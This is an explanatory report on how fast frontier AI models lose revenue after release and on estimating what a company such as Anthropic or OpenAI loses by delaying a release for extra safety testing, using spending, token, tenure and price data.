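# Revenue decay of frontier AI models and the cost of delaying a release

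## What a delayed release costs a company

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable available at a given time. A handful of companies make them, including OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which sells Claude. Each company tends to replace its leading model within months. Before a release, the company tests the new model for dangerous abilities and bad behavior. More testing can delay the release, and a delay usually means lost sales. The cost of delay is the gross profit a company loses by releasing a model later than planned. A company with even a rough estimate of this cost can weigh it against the benefit of the extra weeks of safety work.

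Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Delaying a release by a week would cost Anthropic less than that, and probably much less, because its customers would go on paying for the models it already sells.

### How a company earns money from a model

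InterCapital, an investment site, describes three channels at Anthropic. Developers and businesses pay for what they use, with no minimum. Large firms sign fixed-rate contracts for guaranteed capacity. Individuals subscribe, at $20 a month for the Claude Pro plan. The meter for paid use runs in tokens, units of text of about three quarters of an English word each. Amazon and Google also resell Anthropic's models through their cloud marketplaces, and Anthropic sells no advertising, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reported. OpenAI was bringing advertisements to some ChatGPT users in January 2026, which could add $2 billion to $15 billion a year by the estimate of Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*

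The revenue lost to a delay depends on how a company's customers pay. A subscriber pays the same $20 whether or not a new model comes out that month, so a short delay loses only the revenue from people who cancel and people who would have joined. A firm with a fixed-rate contract has already committed its money, but a metered customer can start sending work to a rival's model immediately. Anthropic is highly exposed to this risk. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that much of its revenue came without long-term commitments from customers.

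Unlike most software, a model also costs its maker real money every time someone uses it. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, which is mostly computing, and gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Lee (2026), in *How to think about AI company finances*, explains the idea with a coffee shop. The beans for a cup cost $2, the cup sells for $4, and so the gross margin is 50%. The shop's $6,000 monthly rent stays out of the sum, because the owner owes it however many cups she sells. For an AI company the beans are the computing that answers requests, and training new models belongs with the rent. (The analogy needs one patch. OpenAI gives away a lot of coffee: Sevilla and colleagues put its 2025 computing bill for people who pay nothing at around $4 billion, close to half of what it spent on answering requests.)

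Estimates of gross margin vary. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's at about 30% in the months when GPT-5 was its leading model, and they cite a projection of about 40% that Anthropic made in December 2025. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated about 44% for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. According to Anthropic's accounts, all of its computing and infrastructure cost 48% of revenue in that quarter and 58%, or $9.9 billion, in the third. Sacra, a research firm, warns that the third-quarter total covers more than serving customers. Subtracting that total leaves 42% of revenue, but Anthropic's gross margin may well have been higher, because it excludes the cost of training new models. Other direct costs, such as customer support, lower it a little. For rough work, 30% to 50% is a defensible range.

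Using gross profit to measure the cost of a delay assumes that when sales disappear, the cost of serving them disappears too. But according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic has signed seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion, and 70% of that sum is non-cancellable, so the company pays whether or not it uses the capacity. If a delay left those machines idle, Anthropic's loss would nearly equal the lost revenue, and gross profit would understate it. Idle machines seem unlikely at the moment, because Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing at prices well above those of its long-term contracts, which suggests a shortage of capacity. During a shortage, a delay frees machines for older models or research, or lets the company rent fewer of the expensive ones.

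### Why the earnings fall

A model's value falls because customers get better alternatives, even though its trained parameters will give the same quality of answer a year from now. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure" for this reason.

Some of the alternatives come from rivals with better models. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes part of the slowdown to model quality, because users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. This is one commentator's reading, and he also mentions a possible seasonal dip and trouble over data retention. Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in the third quarter, so falling behind may slow a company's growth long before its revenue declines.

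Other alternatives are only as good but much cheaper. Many are open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that the chipmaker Nvidia can afford to offer such models at low cost because it mainly wants to sell chips, and that this could push down Anthropic's prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, had already taken about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, equal to about 3.5% of its $17 billion in sales. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that was a response to rivals.

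A model also loses revenue when its maker releases a successor. Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*), and few customers would stay with Opus 5 after that. But most of the money that leaves Opus 5 for Opus 5.5 stays at Anthropic, so Opus 5's revenue would collapse at very little cost to the company. Anyone who uses a model's revenue curve to estimate the cost of a delay has to separate customers who left the company from those who upgraded.

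The standard measure of the fall is the decay rate, λ, which is the proportion by which a model's weekly revenue falls each week. If λ is 0.05, a model that brings in $100 million this week brings in $95 million next week and about $90 million the week after. The half-life, the time revenue takes to fall by half, is about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by λ, or about 14 weeks at 5% a week. A constant rate is a simplification, because revenue probably climbs for a while after launch as customers move over, then drops in steps when competitors release something.

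A model's revenue can decay quickly while its developer's total revenue grows rapidly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, while the company replaced its leading model several times.

### Two profit paths

To find the cost of delay, draw two lines into the future. One traces the company's weekly gross profit if it releases the model on the planned date. The other traces it if the company releases some weeks later and everything else about the world stays the same. The cost of delay is the total gap between them:

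C(d) = Σ [ G₀(t) − G_d(t) ]

Here d is the delay in weeks, G₀(t) is gross profit in week t if the release is on time, G_d(t) is gross profit in the same week if the release is d weeks late, and the sum runs over every week in which the two differ.

A hypothetical company's current models bring in $100 million a week at a gross margin of 50%, for a steady gross profit of $50 million a week. A new model would raise weekly revenue to $160 million and gross profit to $80 million. The extra $30 million would then shrink by 5% a week, because rivals are improving on their own schedules regardless of when this company launches. The company delays the release by four weeks.

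| Week | Gross profit, released on time ($m) | Gross profit, released four weeks late ($m) | Gap ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 50.0 | 28.5 |
| 3 | 77.1 | 50.0 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 50.0 | 25.7 |
| 5 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 0 |

The gaps add up to $111 million. Simply multiplying $160 million in weekly revenue by four weeks gives $640 million, nearly six times too much. The company would have spent half of that on serving customers, and it still earns $200 million of the remaining $320 million from its current models, which leaves $120 million. The other $9 million comes off because the new model's advantage would have shrunk during those four weeks even if it had been released on time.

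The $200 million baseline is what the company would earn during the delay from the models it already sells. A new model's incremental gross profit is what it adds above that baseline. In this example, the baseline is the largest correction after the cost of serving customers, and it is also the hardest number for an outsider to look up.

The cost of a delay depends on when the advantage starts to shrink. If the 5% weekly decline starts at launch instead, and the company will replace the model at the end of week 20 either way, a model released four weeks late still earns $30 million in its first week. The company loses the last four weeks of sales, when the extra profit has fallen to between $11 million and $13 million a week, so the delay costs about $49 million. The table's assumption seems closer to how AI companies compete, since a rival doesn't postpone its release because another company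 is late. But customers take time to switch after a launch, so the decline does partly start at release.

### Late release and late training

"Delay" can mean holding back a finished model or training it later, and the economics are different.

When a company holds back a finished model, it has already paid for the training. That spending is the same whether the company releases the model now or later, so it isn't part of the cost of delay, however large it is. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5. During the delay, the model's abilities stay fixed while the market changes, though the company's own staff may be using the model.

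When a company starts training later or pauses a run, it temporarily frees expensive computers for other work. It may also end up with a better model, since its researchers keep finding better methods. A full estimate of the cost of a training delay would include these benefits, but the estimate here counts only the delay to the release. A three-week pause that pushes the release back three weeks therefore costs the same as holding back a finished model for three weeks. If the engineers make up the time before launch, the pause costs nothing by this measure. Estimating the cost of the 2026 delays at OpenAI and Anthropic requires first working out how far each one pushed back a release.

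### Four quantities to estimate

1. **The new model's weekly profit.** Companies publish accounts for the whole business. Sevilla and colleagues ran into this with GPT-5 and had to treat everything OpenAI sold in those months as one bundle. Any figure for a single model therefore rests on somebody's assumption about how to divide the total.

2. **The decay rate.** It sets how much the late model has lost by the time it arrives. Prices, usage and market share all carry some information about it, and each can mislead.

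3. **The baseline.** The invented company's held steady at $50 million a week, which was generous. If customers had drifted off during the wait, so that the current models made $50 million, $48 million, $46 million and $44 million, the cost would have risen from $111 million to $123 million, and further if those customers never came back. The evidence from Anthropic points both ways. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much. A baseline like that grows, fast. But Anthropic kept releasing new models throughout that year, and some of the extra spending was surely for them, so carrying the same growth into a period with no new model would set the baseline too high.

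4. **Whether later releases slip too.** If the invented company's next model also came out four weeks late, with the same advantage to lose, the bill would double to about $223 million, and it would go on rising with every further release that slipped. A lot hangs on whether the company's researchers can use the held-back model themselves. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic has told investors that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress. If the model is safe enough to use inside the company during the extra weeks of testing, its successors can stay roughly on schedule. If the safety problem is bad enough to keep it from the researchers as well, they lose their best tool for those weeks, and the next release probably moves.

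## Measuring how fast a model loses customers and revenue

No AI company publishes weekly revenue for each of its models, so outsiders have to infer the decay rate from other data. The closest substitute is spending on each model by a sample of customers. Token usage, the share of customers who come back, and the time a model stays ahead of its successors and rivals are easier to find, but turning them into revenue takes more guesswork.

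### Spending on each model

Ramp, a payments company, has the best public data on what businesses spend on AI. Its main index draws on more than 85,000 American businesses, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). But the index tracks only which AI companies a business pays, as The Decoder noted in *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. A business that cuts its Claude bill by 90% still counts as an Anthropic customer. For individual models, Ramp uses a smaller sample, the firms that manage their token spending through one of its products.

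Claude Fable 5 was the most capable and most expensive model on the market when Anthropic launched it in June 2026. About a month later, it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses in the smaller sample bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their Anthropic spending, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of the spending. Two months after the launch, Fable 5's share of Anthropic spending had stalled at 11%, Fortune reported in *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026).

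Fable 5 had no decline to measure in those months because it had never taken over from the older Claude models. Its launch was also unusual. The Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) reports that the US government limited the rollout in June, and that the cheaper Opus 5, which Anthropic released in late July, overtook Fable 5 in business spending within weeks.

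The smaller sample leaves out consumers and leans toward technology firms. Ramp thinks this makes Fable 5's adoption look higher than it was. Technology firms probably also drop a model sooner than other customers do, which would make the sample overstate the speed of the decline too.

The most recent month of spending data is the least reliable. Ramp first reported that the top 1% of businesses spent a median of about $7,400 per employee on AI in July, then raised the figure to about $8,000 as late transactions arrived. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put August at $7,205, an apparent fall of 9.7%. Late transactions may have shrunk that fall too, and many engineers take August off. By October the figure was $10,200 (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). A decay curve fitted through the August figure would have shown a decline that soon reversed.

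### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. It is the main public source of usage data because it publishes the number of tokens each model handles. However, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts its share of the market for running models at just under 1%. According to *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), OpenRouter's data also omit consumer apps such as ChatGPT and some popular coding tools, and programming and role-play with fictional characters make up a disproportionate share of its traffic.

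Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the leading model on OpenRouter typically holds the top position for only a few months. The ten biggest models in December 2025 had held 20% of the market four months earlier, and ten months earlier none of them existed. Switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so its users probably leave a model faster than a bank with a year-long contract would.

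Token shares also differ from revenue shares, because frontier models cost more per token. Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, calculated that about 84% of tokens on OpenRouter went to models scoring more than 10% below the best available. Ramp's customers, by contrast, spent 69.5% of their money on the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI in October, according to Kharazian. About a month earlier, Ramp had put such models' share of tokens at only 45%. If customers use more cheap tokens for routine work, a frontier model's token share falls even when its revenue holds steady.

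A model's revenue can also rise while its share falls, because the market is growing. According to Fradkin, OpenRouter's traffic rose from around 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion between January and April 2025. A model that lost half its share over those months would still have ended with about two and a half times as many tokens. The change in a model's revenue is the change in its share multiplied by the growth of the market. If its share falls 5% a week while total spending grows 3% a week, its revenue falls about 2% a week (0.95 × 1.03 = 0.979).

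### Customers who come back

Another approach follows a cohort, the customers who started using a model in the same month, and counts how many still use it later. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, wrote that AI models keep between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% of their customers after five months.

The numbers come from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter users. The 40% figure applies to two unusually loyal cohorts, people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. The study describes high churn almost everywhere else. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, retention was equally poor in every cohort. The high single digits appear to be Tunguz's own reading of the study's charts.

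Most of the customer loss comes early, and the customers who remain tend to stay, so a constant rate of loss fits poorly. If the rate were constant, keeping 40% of customers for five months (about 22 weeks) would mean losing about 4% of the remaining customers each week, a half-life of about 17 weeks. Keeping 8% would mean losing about 11% each week, a half-life of six weeks.

Retention probably makes revenue look more fragile than it is, for three reasons:

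- A customer who upgrades from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 counts as lost to Sonnet 4, though Anthropic still gets the money.
- A cohort can only shrink, while a model keeps gaining new customers for some time after launch.
- Every user counts equally. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers, and many of the users who vanish after a month were probably just trying the model out.

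The study's definition of retention has the opposite effect. Aubakirova and colleagues count users as retained in any month they are active, even after months away, so some DeepSeek cohorts grew for a while as people came back.

### Flagship tenure and time at the top

Flagship tenure is the time between a model's release and its replacement as the company's leading model. Anyone can calculate it from public release dates. The table uses dates compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute, and covers only models that had been replaced by May 2026.

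| Company | Leading models, in order | Days as flagship | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 98, 28, 84, 49 | 65 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 75, 111, 73, 70 | 82 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 version), Gemini 3 Pro | 154, 93 | 124 |

The averages depend on which models count as flagships. The table leaves out GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. It also lists only Opus models as Anthropic's flagships, although the cheaper Sonnet 4.5, released 55 days after Opus 4.1, outscored it. Counting Sonnet 4.5 as a flagship would cut Anthropic's average to 66 days.

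The tenures of Anthropic's models got shorter later in 2026. Opus 5 arrived 45 days after Fable 5 and scored 61 to Fable 5's 60 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. Fable 5.1 followed 39 days after that.

Tenure measures how often a company updates its products. Customers can leave well before the replacement arrives, or keep paying for the old model long afterward. But tenure limits how long a new model can earn extra money as the flagship. The hypothetical model in the previous section had 20 weeks before its replacement, but by these averages 9 to 18 weeks would be more typical.

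How long a model stays at the top of a benchmark ranking depends partly on its competitors. *Darwin's Finches in AI*, a post by Tunguz, lists four cases of one company matching another's model, which took 366, 11, 141 and 41 days, an average of 140 days. Tunguz later cited that post when he wrote that the average frontier model stays on top for 41 days, but 41 days is only the time DeepSeek took to match OpenAI's first reasoning model.

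Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a better estimate of how long a model leads. Between August 2025 and April 2026 the top score went from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and then GPT-5.5. The first five led for 103, 23, 56, 14 and 63 days, an average of 52. Counting OpenAI's more expensive Pro versions separately would shorten the average, so 41 days may be roughly right, even though the post it comes from doesn't support it.

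Some of these leads were too small for most customers to notice. GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, and Epoch AI's margin of error on each score is several points. Larger gains seem more likely to make customers switch, but they are rarer. Tunguz found that gains of at least three points on the Artificial Analysis index came about 3.5 months apart.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

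The number of months that cheaper open-weight models take to match a frontier model roughly indicates how long its maker can charge a premium for that quality.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models from January to late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when the best closed model wasn't significantly better. The test is lenient, because an open-weight model passes if it comes out ahead in just 5% of simulated comparisons. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the gap rises to six months.

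The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different index from Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out. Lags measured on release day therefore understate how far behind open-weight developers are on average.

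Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to the public tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete.

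Most customers keep using closed models even after open-weight models catch up. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, yet consistently handled less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. Ramp's update on August spending found that only 6.4% of its business customers that paid for AI used the platforms that serve open-weight models. Kharazian's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible effect on how many businesses paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The lag before open-weight models catch up therefore shows when customers get a cheaper option, but revenue probably falls more slowly than that lag suggests.

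### Fitting a half-life

You can estimate the half-life from a weekly series of shares in a few minutes with a spreadsheet. Weekly totals work better than daily ones because business use of AI drops sharply on weekends (Stevens 2026, *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*). Here is a hypothetical model's share of all spending over ten weeks, in which a rival releases a better model at the start of week 6.

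| Week | Share of spending (%) | Natural log of share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 2.97 |
| 2 | 18.7 | 2.93 |
| 3 | 18.3 | 2.91 |
| 4 | 17.6 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 2.84 |
| 6 | 13.0 | 2.56 |
| 7 | 12.6 | 2.53 |
| 8 | 12.2 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 11.8 | 2.47 |

If the share shrinks by a constant proportion, its logarithm falls in a straight line:

ln S(t) = ln S(0) − λt

Here S(t) is the share in week t, and λ is the slope of a straight line fitted to the natural log of S(t) over time, with the minus sign removed. A λ of 0.05 means a weekly fall of 4.9%, not 5%, but the data are not precise enough for the difference to matter. The half-life in weeks is 0.693 divided by λ.

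Fitting a single smooth curve to all ten weeks gives a λ of 0.067 and a half-life of about 10 weeks, but this overstates the steady decay because it includes a one-time drop. In weeks 0 to 5, λ is 0.031, for a half-life of about 22 weeks, and it is almost the same in weeks 6 to 9. Between weeks 5 and 6, the share dropped to 13.0%, which is 22% below the 16.6% expected from the earlier trend.

It's better to estimate the slow decline and the sudden drop separately, then combine them using an assumption about how often such drops happen. A 22% drop lowers the natural log by about 0.246. If a rival causes one every 15 weeks, roughly the interval between Tunguz's big jumps, the drops add 0.246 ÷ 15 = 0.016 to the weekly rate, bringing it to 0.047, a half-life of about 15 weeks. With a drop every 30 weeks, the half-life is about 18 weeks.

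The fit should exclude the first few weeks after a launch. Fradkin found that usage of a new model jumps at release and settles within a few weeks, and sometimes keeps growing after that. Including the jump would hide the decline or even make λ negative.

### Upgrades and departures

In the invented example, the customers went to a rival, but the same drop could happen because the maker released a better model of its own. Distinguishing the two cases requires the company's total share. If the old model fell from 17.2% to 13.0% while its successor took 3.5%, the company's total would fall only to 16.5%. The company would lose 4% of its share, compared with about a quarter for the old model.

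Much of the usage that older Claude models lose seems to go to newer Claude models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell right away, while Fradkin saw no obvious change in rival models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. Demirer and colleagues later found the same pattern across the Sonnet models. If Anthropic had delayed 3.7, many of its customers would probably have stayed on 3.5 for a few more weeks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, grew quickly without visibly taking usage from other models, so most of that usage might not have happened on OpenRouter if Google had delayed the release.

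Customers of different companies also upgrade at different speeds. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, an a16z survey of large firms, found that 75% of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its newest models at the time, in their products. Only 46% of OpenAI's customers were using GPT-5.2 or its Pro version, and many kept older models that worked well enough. An old OpenAI model may therefore lose customers and revenue more slowly than an old Claude model, even if both companies retain their customers equally well.

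Ramp's breakdown for July 2026, which Willison (2026) relayed in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, shows how much the results can vary within one family. Opus 4.8 led the Claude models with 28.0%. Opus 4.6 still had 6.9%, Opus 4.7 had 1.7% and Opus 4.5 had 0.7%. (The ten Claude models listed add up to 63%, so these appear to be shares of spending on all companies' models.)

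If each older Opus model once had the 28% share that Opus 4.8 had in July, their half-lives, counted from release, are about 11 weeks for Opus 4.6, six for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.7. This assumption is crude, and Opus 4.7 may never have come near 28%. Still, Opus 4.6 earned four times as much as Opus 4.7 despite being older, so age alone is a poor guide to what a model earns. Much of the revenue these models lost presumably went to Opus 4.8, so their half-lives are far too short for estimating what Anthropic would lose by delaying a release.

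Some customers stay with the same developer but move to a cheaper model. Ramp found that growth in usage over the summer came mostly from standard models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet, and some businesses told Ramp they were setting company-wide defaults to limit the use of frontier models. The developer keeps these customers but may earn less from them, so a customer count would not show any lost revenue.

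The cost of a delay depends on how fast the new model's advantage over what customers could otherwise use decays. Nobody has measured this rate directly, but assuming that the advantage halves each time the market catches up gives a rough range. The rate is about 9% a week if catching up takes 52 days, the average time at the top of Epoch AI's index. It is about 4.6% if catching up takes the 3.5 months between big jumps, and about 2.7% if it takes the six months of Epoch AI's stricter open-weight test. For rough estimates, a range of 3% to 9% a week is reasonable, with 5% as a middle value. The low end suits companies whose customers rarely switch.

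## What falling token prices do and do not show

Companies publish their prices per million tokens, so prices are much easier to track than the revenue of a single model. The usual measure of falling AI prices is the fixed-performance price, the lowest price at which any model on the market reaches a given benchmark score. It falls several-fold a year, but this is not the rate at which a single model's revenue decays, because it describes the whole market and the price of any one model may not fall at all.

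### Building a fixed-performance price

The crudest estimate of the decline compares just two prices. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021, when it was the only model that could score 42 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Three years later, a16z found a model with the same score for $0.06, a 1,000-fold fall, or 10-fold a year.

A better version uses the prices in between. It lists, in order of release, every model that reaches a chosen score on a benchmark, and keeps only those cheaper than all the earlier ones on the list. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their prices over time. The slope of the line is the rate at which the price falls.

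Epoch AI did this in 2025 for six benchmarks. One of its series starts from GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The prices are averages that weight input tokens (the text a customer sends) three times as heavily as output tokens (the text the model writes).

| Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
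| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, but the price didn't fall steadily. It dropped 46-fold in eleven weeks in the spring of 2024, then hardly moved for seven months. The first and last prices alone give a fall of about 27-fold a year, so the estimated rate depends a good deal on how the line is fitted to the six points.

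Epoch AI found that the token price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold across all the benchmarks and scores. The fastest falls began after January 2024. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The study left out reasoning models, which write long workings before they answer, because their price per token makes them look cheaper than they are. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the study less than ideal evidence, partly because developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

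### Pricing the whole job

In *The Price of Progress* (2026, first released in November 2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price of those tokens, so a model that uses ten times as many tokens at the same price per token costs ten times as much. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and their main results exclude any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

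The cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 5.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5). On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell 11.7-fold a year (interval 5.3 to 25.9). Gundlach and colleagues summarize the decline as 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

The evidence is weakest for programming, which matters most commercially and made up nearly half of recent usage on OpenRouter in Demirer and colleagues' data. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the estimated fall in price was 4.7-fold, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all.

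How fast prices fell also depended on the level of quality. The price of a given level fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year among those with the lowest. A new frontier model starts in the top group, so the price of matching it may fall faster than average at first. However, each group contains only part of an already small sample.

Gundlach and colleagues also split the fall in prices between cheaper hardware, better algorithms and competition. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so sellers can't charge much more than it costs to run, and its price falls mostly because technology improves. Hardware gets about 1.4 times cheaper a year for the same performance. Dividing that out of the open-weight trend leaves roughly a 3-fold fall a year from better algorithms. Closed models got cheaper faster than open-weight ones, and the researchers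 attribute the difference to competition, which forces makers to accept thinner margins.

The table applies this method to their published results. The factors in each column multiply to give the total, apart from rounding.

| Cause of the annual fall | Science questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition (trend for all models ÷ open-weight trend) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
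| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The cause of a price decline matters because the cost of delay is lost gross profit. Cheaper hardware lowers a maker's costs along with its prices, so its profit may hold up. A price cut forced by competition directly reduces profit. Better algorithms may or may not lower the cost of running an existing model. A maker can use a faster method of running models on one it already sells, but if the saving comes from training a smaller model to do the same work, the old model costs as much to run as before.

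The newer estimate in Epoch AI's 2026 article is also "very roughly" 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell about 3-fold in those eight months, or roughly 5-fold a year. Since the number of tokens fell almost 9-fold, the price per token must have nearly tripled.

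### From annual falls to weekly rates

To compare these figures with the decay rates in the previous section, divide the natural logarithm of the annual fall by 52:

weekly rate = ln(annual fall) ÷ 52

| Annual fall | Weekly rate | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3.1% | 22 weeks |
| 10-fold | 4.4% | 16 weeks |
| 40-fold | 7.1% | 10 weeks |
| 900-fold | 13.1% | 5 weeks |

The rates for 5-fold and 10-fold price declines are both within the range of 3% to 9% a week estimated from how long models stay ahead. This agreement is mildly reassuring, since both measures depend on how quickly the rest of the market improves.

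The weekly rate can be used to estimate how much a company would have to cut the price of a finished model if it delayed the release. If the price of a given level of quality falls 10-fold a year, a model released four weeks late has to cost 16% less to be as good a deal as it would have been on time. At 5-fold a year, it has to cost 12% less. A company with no close rival could still charge the original price.

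### What flagships cost in 2026

Makers rarely change the list price of a closed model once it is on sale. Demirer and colleagues found a price change in 1.8% of the weeks they observed for closed models, or 0.9% when they gave heavily used models more weight. At those rates, a model that spends 12 weeks as the flagship has a 10% to 20% chance of at least one price change. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such price change in their data.

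An old model can cost more than its replacement. In September 2026, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but $2 and $10 for the newer Sonnet 5, according to *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026), a guide by the software vendor eesel AI.

Makers mostly change their prices when they release a new model. The last column below uses the same three-to-one weighting as Epoch AI.

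| Model | Released | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 | $3.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | $15 | $5.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 | $30 | $11.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 | $25 | $10 |
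| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $10 | $50 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $16 |

The OpenAI prices come from ModelPricing's *OpenAI API Pricing*, OpenAI's own price list, and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The Claude prices come from eesel AI and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The table leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in the summer of 2026, because OpenAI was selling it at a promotional price until at least November 21.

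OpenAI's flagship price rose almost sixfold between August 2025 and September 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of all models fell from about $30 per million tokens to under $0.50 over the three years to early 2026, but that flagship prices followed a very different path from those of cheap models. The median counts every model equally, including cheap ones that few customers use. Demirer and colleagues found that the sharp drop in prices on OpenRouter ended in early 2024 and that the range of prices then stayed fairly stable.

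Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how far the two kinds of price can diverge. Opus 5 came out 45 days later, and Anthropic described it as close to Fable 5 at half the price, according to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026). The fixed-performance price had roughly halved in about six weeks, or nearly 11% a week, but Fable 5 itself still cost $10 and $50 in September.

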